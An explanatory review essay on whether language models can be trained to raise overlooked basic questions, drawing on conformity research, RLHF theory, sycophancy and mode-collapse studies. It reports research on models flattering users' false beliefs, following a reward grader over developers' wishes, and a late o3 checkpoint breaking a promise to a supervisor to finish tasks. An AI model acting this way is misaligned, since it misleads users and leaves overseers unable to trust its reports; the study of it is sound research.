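# Can language models be trained to raise the naive question nobody else asks?

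## What a naive question is and why groups leave it unasked

A naive question is a basic question about a goal, a premise or a missing fact that everyone involved has passed over. Asking one rarely takes expertise. For example, a new employee might ask why the office files the same form twice, or a patient might ask the surgeon which knee the operation is on. Often there is a good answer that nobody had bothered to say aloud. When there isn't, the question saves the group a lot of careful work on the wrong thing.

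Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now take part in much of this work, mostly by following instructions. Researchers disagree about whether developers can train them to raise the naive question at the right moment instead. This is difficult partly because several different kinds of reply are called "asking", and partly because capable people often fail to ask too.

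This report uses an invented example throughout. A company sells a water pump with a ninety-page manual. Its product team gives a model two bids and asks which vendor should translate the manual. The model can pick a vendor by comparing price, speed and references, but nobody has asked whether any customer reads the manual.

### Three forms of the question

A clarifying question asks the user for information that the task needs but the request leaves out. If a team requests a translation, the obvious clarifying question is "Into which languages?" That question is hardly naive, because someone on the team knows the answer and forgot to include it. "Which customers will use the translation?" has the same form, but it's possible that nobody on the team knows the answer.

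Dialogue researchers draw the category more narrowly. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) separate clarifications, which clear up what an earlier message meant, from follow-ups, which ask for more about something already understood. They pass on a test in which a question is probably a clarification if it sounds awkward with "O.K." in front. "O.K. Do you mean the printed manual?" sounds awkward. "O.K. And who reads it?" sounds fine, so the question that matters most to the pump company would count as a follow-up. Human teachers clarified in just under 4 percent of their messages, and people giving emotional support did so in about 3 percent. GPT-3.5, writing replies at the same points, clarified in 0.6 percent of the teaching messages and none of the emotional support messages. That model is long out of date, but the human figures show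 that good listeners don't clarify constantly either.

A premise challenge is a reply saying that something the request takes for granted is false or doubtful. If the team had attached its web statistics, the model might answer that the request assumes customers rely on the manual, while the online copy had forty visits last year. Requests assume their premises more or less strongly, and *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) uses a five-step scale for this. The scale starts with a neutral query (do customers read the manual?) and rises to a tentative belief, a flat presupposition that usually invokes supporting evidence, a request for a report supporting the claim, and a demand for such a report with citations. Some premises are implicit in a question's grammar. In one method from *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026),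 a model checks a question for false assumptions by working through a list of its implicit ones. The prompt adds to every list the assumption that the question has a clear and single answer, as "Which of these two vendors?" implies.

A framing challenge is a question about whether the stated problem is the right one to solve. For example, if the team wants fewer support calls from abroad, someone could ask whether a one-page picture guide would do more than any translation. This can be a good question even if everything in the request is true, customers read the manual, and both vendors are excellent.

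Programmers know a version of this as the XY problem, in which a person asks about an attempted solution rather than the actual problem, such as how to fit a louder car stereo when the engine is rattling. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this by adding a confident but wrong suggestion from the user to each task in six existing sets, leaving the tasks as solvable as before. Scores fell for all five models, with a single exception on one set. On a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 67.4 to 36.0 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8, generally the most resistant, dropped from 67.9 to 61.7. The vendor request is harder in one respect, because the pump company's purpose appears nowhere in its message, whereas the *XYEval* tasks still state what the user really needs alongside the bad advice.

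Published tests do not always distinguish the premise from the framing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) instructs a judging model to decide whether a piece of advice "challenges the premise", and defines the premise as the user's whole stance, including the belief that "this is the problem". The instructions are usefully strict, because words like "but" and "however" are not enough to count as a challenge. For example, a reply that recommends the cheaper vendor but warns about its delivery times still fully accepts the user's framing.

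These forms require different abilities from a model. Asking for clarification requires noticing a gap, challenging a premise requires knowing a fact, and challenging a framing requires guessing at a purpose that nobody has written down.

### Why people keep quiet

The most famous experiment on conformity used an easy task. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seated seven to nine college men in a room and had them say aloud, in turn, which of three lines matched a fourth. He had coached all but one of them to give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People ordinarily get this wrong less than 1 percent of the time, but the 123 uncoached subjects gave the majority's wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their choices. About a quarter of them never did. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found a similar result in Switzerland, with an error rate of 33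 percent, or 25 percent when they paid for correct answers. When they asked about politics instead of lines, conformity was 38 percent.

Asch's subjects gave different reasons in interviews for going along with the majority. Some quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right. Some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results. Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they had to hide. Asch also varied the group. People erred 3.6 percent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 percent against two and 31.8 percent against three. Larger majorities made little further difference. One truthful partner cut errors by three quarters. Even a dissenter whose answer was further off than the majority's brought them down to 9 percent, which suggests that a lone objection can free other people to speak even if it is a poor one.

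Still, Asch's subjects could see the right answer, and the experimenter asked each of them for it. Nobody is asking the product team whether customers read the manual, so a team member can stay silent without saying anything false.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when members of a group systematically misjudge what the others think or feel. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the social psychologist Floyd Allport. In a lecture, for example, confused students may stay silent when invited to ask questions, and each concludes from the silence that the others have understood. The review describes a 1987 study by Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland in which confused participants admitted that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking the experimenter for help. They thought the other participants had stayed put because they weren't confused.

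The review gives two reasons why people who are hiding their own confusion take everyone else's calm at face value. First, people overestimate how much of their inner state shows, so each student believes they look more puzzled than the rest. Second, people feel their own fear of embarrassment directly but can only guess at other people's, so they come to think it influences their own behavior more than it influences others'.

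*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* defends a definition of pluralistic ignorance with four conditions, amending an earlier one by Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen. Suppose P is the thought that nobody knows whether customers read the manual. Everyone on the team believes P. Everyone believes that all the others believe the opposite. Everyone acts as if the opposite were true, because speaking up might have bad social consequences. And everyone treats the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what the others believe.

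Bjerring and his co-authors think that the mistaken belief about the others is often reasonable, because what a person can observe outweighs what they know from introspection. The reply is that each member knows their own silence is misleading and has no good reason to think themselves unusual, so they ought to suspend judgment about the others. That seems right for a small team, and it makes silence poor evidence that anyone has settled the matter. An exception is when there is separate testimony, such as an instructor's false but believable announcement that every past student found the topic easy. A model that reads only the team's message may be in a similar position, because it has the confident wording but can't see anyone's face.

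### A question that no single member has reason to ask

Pluralistic ignorance requires that people privately have the doubt, but in a hidden profile they may not. A hidden profile is a group task that members can solve only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the idea. One of its illustrations has three people and eleven facts of equal weight, seven for one option and four for the other. The pump company fits this pattern well.

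Three colleagues are deciding whether to translate a manual at all. All three know four reasons to do it: a competitor has a translated manual, the budget exists, the sales director promised it, and two bids are already in. They also all know one reason against it, the cost. The other six reasons against it are scattered among the three of them.

| Team member | Reasons against that only this member knows | Against, in total | For, in total |
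|---|---|---|---|
| Support lead | Callers ask things that page one explains; most say they threw the manual away | 3 | 4 |
| Web manager | The online manual had forty visits last year; visitors left within seconds | 3 | 4 |
| Sales representative | Distributors write their own guides; buyers abroad already use the English menu | 3 | 4 |
| The three together | All six | 7 | 4 |

Each member weighs three against four and so favours translating. If they voted now, they would all agree, but their decision would go against the evidence the three of them hold between them.

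Discussion often fails to fix this, and Stasser and Titus explain why. A fact known to three people has three chances of coming up. Suppose each person mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. A shared fact then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, and a private one with probability 0.3. On average the group hears 2.6 reasons for translating and 2.5 against, so the case sounds about evenly balanced when there are actually seven reasons against and four for. People also tend to bring up facts that support the view they already hold. If that lowers each person's chance of mentioning a contrary fact to 0.2, the group hears 2.6 reasons for and only 1.7 against.

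In the experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom had eight good points to the others' four. When every member had read everything, 83 percent of groups picked the best candidate. When the good points were divided among the members, 18 percent did, even though the instructions had warned that members might hold different information. In the condition designed to produce a false consensus, discussion raised support for the favoured but inferior candidate from 61 to 75 percent. All seven groups that chose correctly with divided information had started with at least two members who already preferred the best candidate. Later research is consistent with these results. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, summarise a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups talk much more about what everyone knows than about what only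 one member knows.

Groups can fail at hidden-profile tasks without any embarrassment, which makes these the most informative of the classic studies for language models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave 65 such tasks to groups of model agents, using fifteen models since overtaken by newer ones. The groups reached 30.1 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once another agent had mentioned it, but they failed to ask what the others might know.

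So a person can ask a naive question without doubting the plan. The support lead has no particular reason to oppose the translation, and she could ask "does anyone know whether customers read this thing?" while still supporting it. The question would bring out most of the missing facts in a minute.

### How developers make an assistant

Whatever keeps a model from asking probably comes from how developers built it. They build an assistant in stages, starting with a base model, which they train only to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. A base model does not reliably answer a message. Given the team's message, it might continue with a recommendation, a colleague's irritated reply, or a third bid.

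Next, developers collect examples of requests with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the model to imitate those replies. If the replies nearly always answer straight away, so will the model.

In preference training, or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), raters see two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. In the standard version, the chance that raters prefer one reply to another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first reply's score minus the second's. A reply that scores one point higher is therefore preferred about 73 percent of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly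 on the raters' choices. In both cases, raters judge a reply that asks the user a question against one that gives a finished answer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts mathematics problems with known solutions, or programming tasks with automatic tests, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. This works only when someone has already set the problem and knows what counts as solving it, and no program can check whether the pump company should be translating its manual.

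There are four views about what to do. The first is that current training suppresses naive questions because raters reward agreement, which teaches models sycophancy, or endorsing a user's view more than the evidence supports. The second is that developers can train models to ask such questions if they reward each question by how useful its answer turns out to be. The third is that dissent should be an assigned role, even though an assigned critic may not believe the objection. Babu and colleagues similarly have a controller order one agent to challenge the leading answer. The fourth is that people, or a structured search through possible questions, should find the questions nobody has asked, because a better-trained conversational model will not.

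## The case that training for approval suppresses questions

Thomas Wolf, a cofounder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave the best-known statement of the first view in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*. He was responding to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead.

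### Wolf's obedient students

Wolf begins with his own schooling, where he got top marks because he could see where the teacher was heading and predict the exam questions. As a doctoral student, he discovered that he was a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and he found it hard to question what he had learned. He suspects that being good at school was part of the reason.

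He compares language models to pupils still at school. Benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath consist of very hard problems with definite answers, so a model scores well by finding answers the examiners already know, and would score nothing for replying with a better problem.

Developers are therefore building "very obedient students", which Wolf thinks is perfect for making assistants but useless for scientific revolutions. A revolution needs someone to ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?" when the textbooks and the experts all agree. One of his examples is CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as a bacterial immune system when Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. Wolf wants developers to find a way to reward models for doubting what they have learned. He also suggests taking a recent discovery that a model cannot know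 about and testing whether the model starts asking the right questions.

Wolf's claim in the essay that models had generated no new knowledge is no longer true, although he also expected them to produce elegant proofs soon and counted those as straight-A work. His examples are on the scale of overturning physics, much grander than a naive question such as whether customers read the manual. But his complaint about incentives applies to naive questions too.

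Wolf gave a second reason in an interview that June (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). He said that models predict the most likely thing, while discovery usually needs the most interesting one. Models would have this problem even if nobody had rated their replies.

The essay leaves a gap in the argument about incentives. If training neither rewarded nor punished questions, a model would presumably keep asking them as often as before. Training suppresses questions only if replies that ask them earn less reward than replies that don't.

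### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when one kind of reply does slightly worse than another. They start from the model as it stands before preference training, which they call the base. (In practice it has often already learned from example replies.) In theory, preference training has an exact solution, which is a simple reweighting of the base model's replies:

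new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reply's reward and β is the optimization pressure, which is higher when developers let the model move further from the base model to increase reward. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

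Suppose the base model asks the pump company a question in 5 percent of its replies and picks a vendor in the rest. Each reply that picks a vendor scores 0, and each question scores −1. At β = 1, a question has a weight of e^−1, or about 0.37, and an answer has a weight of 1. Questions then make up (0.05 × 0.37) / (0.05 × 0.37 + 0.95), or about 1.9 percent, of replies. At β = 3, the weight of a question drops to about 0.05, and the model asks in about 0.3 percent of replies.

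Training changes the rate of any behaviour by the covariance, across the base model's replies, between showing the behaviour and the weight e^(βr), divided by the average weight Z. A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average weight than replies overall. In the example, at β = 1, a question has a weight of 0.37 and the average weight is 0.97, so questions fall to 0.37/0.97, or about 38%, of their former share.

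Even a mild preference for answers over questions can have this effect. Under the standard reward model, a one-point deficit means that raters still choose the question over the answer 27 percent of the time, yet at β = 3 the trained model asks only once in about 380 replies. Preference training of this kind doesn't reproduce the raters' split of opinion, and a minority preference can more or less disappear.

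By the same arithmetic, if a question scored one point more than an answer, the rate of questions would rise from 5 percent to 12.5 percent at β = 1 and to 51 percent at β = 3. So under this formula, preference training suppresses questions only when they earn less reward than answers.

How often the base model asks also matters. The size of the shift depends on the share of replies that show the behaviour multiplied by the share that don't, so the shift is small when either share is close to zero. If the base model asks whether anyone reads the manual in one reply out of 10,000, a one-point bonus at β = 3 raises that to about 20 in 10,000, which is still too rare for most users ever to see.

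Averages can mislead when the pressure is high, because e^(βr) grows so fast that a few very high scores dominate. Suppose that nine questions in ten score 1.5 points below an answer because they are tiresome, and the tenth scores 2 points above because it is excellent. Questions then score lower than answers on average, and at β = 1 their share falls from 5 to 4.7 percent. At β = 3 it rises to 68 percent, nearly all of it excellent questions. Shapira and colleagues warn that rare but very appealing sycophantic replies could come to dominate in the same way. For naive questions, the effect gives some hope, provided that the reward model gives good ones high scores.

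### How raters' tastes enter the reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the deficit to comparisons between a reply that agrees with a user's false belief and one that corrects it. When raters compare two replies that both agree, the reward model learns nothing about agreeing versus correcting. Only the mixed pairs can lead it to score one kind of reply higher than the other.

For each mixed pair, let p be the chance that raters choose the agreeing reply. If the reward model can match the raters' choices perfectly, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), averaged over mixed pairs, are positive. If it can't, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the error.

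Raters can therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without the reward favouring it, because a few cases in which they overwhelmingly prefer a correction can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer agreement. Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of picking agreement is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction.

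A rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief, or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies, though they don't test this in their paper. At the pump company, if someone on the product team compared a reply that picks a vendor with one that asks who reads the manual, the same oversight would shape both the request and the rating.

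The researchers also tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a previous answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, so they favoured correction more often than not. The researchers then selected more strongly for reward by generating more replies to each prompt and keeping only the highest-scoring one. Agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The theorem covers questions as well as agreement, but the researchers measured only agreement in these experiments.

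### What raters have preferred

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on human raters in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from a public preference dataset on 23 features, such as whether a reply was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and then used the labels to predict which reply the human rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness.

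A second experiment used 266 misconceptions and the reward model behind Claude 2, which is now several generations old. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher in 45 percent of cases. The comparison deliberately favored sycophancy, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. A one-line question like "does anyone read the manual?" resembles a bare correction, so it too might score much better with a sentence explaining why the answer would change the choice of vendor.

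Rater preferences alone can't explain everything Sharma and colleagues found. Their model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed. During reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy grew and others did not. Using the same reward model to select the best of many replies reduced two of the three forms they measured.

More recent work further weakens the case against raters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed replies from three human preference datasets on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Clarifying questions are the third step, next to soft challenges. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 points among users of a public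 site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in a dataset that samples raters from five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie on the scale.

Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. On valid factual claims, raters preferred agreement by about 14 points in the first two datasets. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, they preferred agreement by 23.4 points on the public site and 3.4 points among the crowdworkers, but preferred disagreement by 2.3 points in the five-country dataset. The preference seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

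Even a weak preference for flattery may be harmful, since optimization can enlarge it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves point out that a dataset full of valid claims may teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. But the claim that raters broadly want flattery looks too strong.

Many developers now have a model, instead of a human rater, score replies against written criteria. The same team tested what happens when those criteria describe pleasant-sounding values. They asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for 20 such values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for "supportiveness" penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and those for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong.

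The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several replies to the same request and strengthens those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, models trained on rules that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on rules for the opposite value. The gap grew during training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 points at step 500. However, the team had found these 20 values by searching for ones that caused problems. Among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

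Some agreement comes from the prompt rather than from training. Adding a description of the user just before the request raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models that had already been trained. But after OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it blamed training.

### Whether questions themselves become rarer

Most of the evidence so far concerns agreeing with false claims, which is a different fault from failing to ask questions. Shaikh and colleagues studied something closer to the failure to ask. They counted three "grounding acts" that people use to check that they understand each other: clarifications, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". In 2023, replies from GPT-3.5 were on average 77.5 percent less likely than human ones to contain such an act. That figure includes acknowledgements, which are not questions;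 for follow-up questions alone, the shortfall was 64 percent.

To find the cause, they compared how open models responded to the same emotional support conversations before and after preference training. DPO (direct preference optimization) is preference training without a separate reward model, while PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses one. The table gives the percentage of replies containing each act.

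| Who replied | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B after imitating examples | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.5 |
| Mistral 7B after DPO as well | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama 7B base model | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama 7B after imitating examples | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 7B after DPO as well | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.1 |
| Llama 7B after PPO as well | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.6 |

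The paper concludes that preference training erodes grounding, but only follow-ups fell every time. After DPO, Mistral acknowledged more and clarified slightly more, though it clarified too rarely for that second increase to mean much. Llama's clarifications stayed almost level after DPO and rose after PPO. The Llama base model clarified about as often as people do, and its clarifications fell most when it was trained to imitate examples, before preference training began.

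For the pump company, follow-ups matter most, because "And who reads it?" is one of them. Timing also got worse. The researchers scored how closely the models' use of each act matched where a human had used it, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect agreement. Llama's score for clarifications fell from 14 to 5 after DPO and to 7 after PPO. The model still clarified nearly as often as before, but less often in the places where a human had.

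A plausible cause appears in the training data. In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for Mistral, 13.8 percent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 percent of rejected ones. A model rated the replies, so these figures, too, reflect a model's preferences, which humans may not share. The shares imply that when only one reply in a pair contained a question, that reply won at most 43 percent of the time, a deficit of roughly 0.3 points. Under the formula, that deficit would lower a 5 percent rate of asking to 3.8 percent at β = 1 and 2.1 percent at β = 3. The estimate is rough because replies with questions may have lost for other reasons, but it suggests that training makes questions less common without coming close to eliminating them.

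Models ask more questions when told to. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, its follow-ups rose from 11 to 42 percent of replies, far above the 28 percent for humans. Their timing improved but was still worse than that of a second human given the same conversation.

### Reinforcement learning and the grader

In the last stage of training, an automatic grader replaces the rater. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that this can create a new form of the tendency to please, in which the model follows whatever it believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers.

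It is hard to tell whether a model is following the grader or the developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by giving two copies of a model different beliefs. They trained the copies on thousands of invented documents, such as company memos and style guides. One copy learned that the grader rewards one coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over the leadership.

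They applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased from early to late in the run, whether the grader was in conflict with the leadership, users or a fictional European law. The model's preferences changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

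A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by breaking that promise. A late version of the model broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke its promise 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively.

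Højmark and colleagues restrict their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, mostly coding, and the trend was clear on only two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two. They did not measure whether models ask questions, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly direct one. If a model asks whether anyone needs a feature instead of building it, it will fail the feature's tests, so a model that follows its grader should learn to build the feature without asking. The 9 percent figure suggests that such a model might also ask readily if it came to believe that graders reward asking. Its questions would then depend on its guess about who is scoring, which would make it an unreliable adviser.

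### Correcting the reward

If the reward causes the problem, developers can try changing it. In the vendor request example, adding one point to every question cancels the deficit and brings the rate back to 5 percent at any β. Shapira and colleagues derive an equivalent correction for sycophancy, which subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply to a request that expresses a false belief. The smallest λ that keeps agreement from rising above the base model's rate is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of agreeing replies and m₀ is that of correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. They prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary preference training would produce.

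They analyze the penalty only in theory, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The penalty only undoes the amplification, so a model that was sycophantic to begin with stays that way. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. A more basic obstacle for naive questions is that the penalty applies to beliefs somebody has already marked as false, while a naive question can concern a belief nobody has checked, such as the belief that customers read the manual.

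Developers could instead reward the behaviour they want, but then they have to set the right penalty for overusing it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to hold back and clarify when a question has no answer. It reports that, without a penalty for holding back on answerable questions, the model did very well on the unanswerable ones but became much too cautious on the rest. The strongest of the three penalties tested gave the best balance. A corrected reward may well call for fewer questions. In counselling, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty for replies that ask two or more distinct questions at once, because these overwhelm the person seeking help.

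*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a correction for sycophancy that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. It uses the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec devised for surveys. The model produces 64 replies to a true-or-false question in which the user has stated an opinion. Each reply gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer earns a reward for being more common among the 64 replies than their average prediction. Accurate predictions also earn a reward.

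Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true. Sixty percent of the replies answer "true" and 40 percent answer "false", but the average prediction was that 75 percent would answer "true" and 25 percent "false". The answer "false" then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "true" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Training strengthens the minority answer even though nobody has told the model that it is correct.

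The method worked well on a small model. User pressure changed 23 percent of the model's answers before the training and 4 percent afterwards, while accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Two methods that train on correct answers did about as well with much less computation. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in large groups, sycophantic replies receive less reward on average than honest ones. They do not prove that training will remove sycophancy, and the method so far handles only questions with a fixed set of answers. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers can reverse a model's deference to a stated opinion by changing what they reward.

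Naive questions are harder for this method. If all 64 replies give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, every reply scores zero and the model learns nothing. Extending the method to open-ended requests would not fix this, because a doubt that appears in none of the replies cannot be surprisingly common. If the model questions the manual once in 10,000 replies, only about one in 157 groups of 64 replies would contain the question.

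## The case that post-training narrows what models say

Raters' preference for agreement can make a question too rare to reward, and so can mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few typical answers. Mode collapse can happen even if raters don't care whether a reply agrees with the user. Picking a vendor is the typical response to the pump company's request, so training that favours typical responses will make the question about readers rarer.

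Suppose a model asks "Who reads the manual?" in one out of every 50 replies. If the team generates 20 replies, the chance that at least one contains the question is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. If training cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the chance falls to 2 percent. To have an even chance of seeing the question, the team would need about 35 replies at the original rate and almost 700 at the lower one.

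Most users read a single reply, so they would probably not see the naive question either way. The difference matters more to developers, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model produces during training. *PRISM* (2026) points out that once a model's attempts all repeat the same solution, the rewards provide little new information and improvement stalls.

### Why training might favour typical answers

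*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the narrowing to the preferences of the people who rate replies. Psychologists have long known that people like what is familiar, and the paper argues that raters therefore prefer conventional text to equally good but less typical text. The researchers call this typicality bias. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, they tested for it on 6,874 pairs of replies and found that raters tended to choose the reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability.

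Even a small bias of this kind can make a rare reply much rarer. Suppose raters find two replies equally useful but give each a bonus proportional to the logarithm of its original probability. In the reweighting formula from the previous section, this bonus raises every probability to a power greater than one. If the model originally recommends a vendor 98 percent of the time and asks the question 2 percent of the time, a power of 1.5 reduces the question's share to 0.3 percent, and a power of 2 reduces it to 0.04 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a perfect reward model would cause mode collapse, because it would learn the raters' bias too.

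Reward models seem to give higher scores to common words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single words as answers. Common words scored higher than rare ones in all ten models on a prompt about the "best", and in seven of ten on a prompt about the "worst". The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. But a model that writes predictably doesn't necessarily reward predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own text more predictable but barely changes which writing it rates highly as a judge.

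GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the training objective causes the problem, so better raters would not remove it. The reweighting formula comes from this same objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

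GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula to compare any two replies. With a penalty strength of 0.001, their example of weak regularization, scoring 0.01 points higher multiplies a reply's probability relative to the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If two replies earn the same reward, their relative probabilities don't change, however weak the penalty. A question that starts out 49 times rarer than a recommendation with the same reward therefore stays 49 times rarer.

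*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about equal rewards. Expected return is the average reward, weighted by how often the model produces each outcome. In the paper's simplified model of training, each outcome is reinforced by its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average.

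For example, suppose 78 percent of replies recommend a vendor, 2 percent ask who reads the manual, and 20 percent are useless. Useful replies earn 1 point and useless ones earn 0, so the average is 0.80 and each useful reply has an advantage of 0.20. Multiplying that advantage by each reply's share gives the recommendation a push of 0.156 and the question a push of 0.004, so the recommendation's lead grows even though both earn the same reward. If there were no useless replies, every advantage would be zero and neither would gain.

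In a small demonstration, the researchers gave a program two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The program found both early in training but ended up going to the goal with 35 paths almost every time. A KL penalty resists this drift, and in GX-Chen and colleagues' exact solution it prevents it completely. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, since one describes where training with a penalty should end up and the other describes what works against the penalty during training.

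### How narrow the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then measured how similar the replies were using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

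These scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem. The paper compared them with scores for pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1, and any two sensible replies to the same request will score higher. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead used pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much of the similarity came from answering the same request. Neither team had a usable sample of human replies for comparison.

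Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the replies, and the remaining ideas were spread thinly over 36 other images. Most of those images appeared only when a model listed several metaphors, which suggests that a single answer shows only part of what a model could say.

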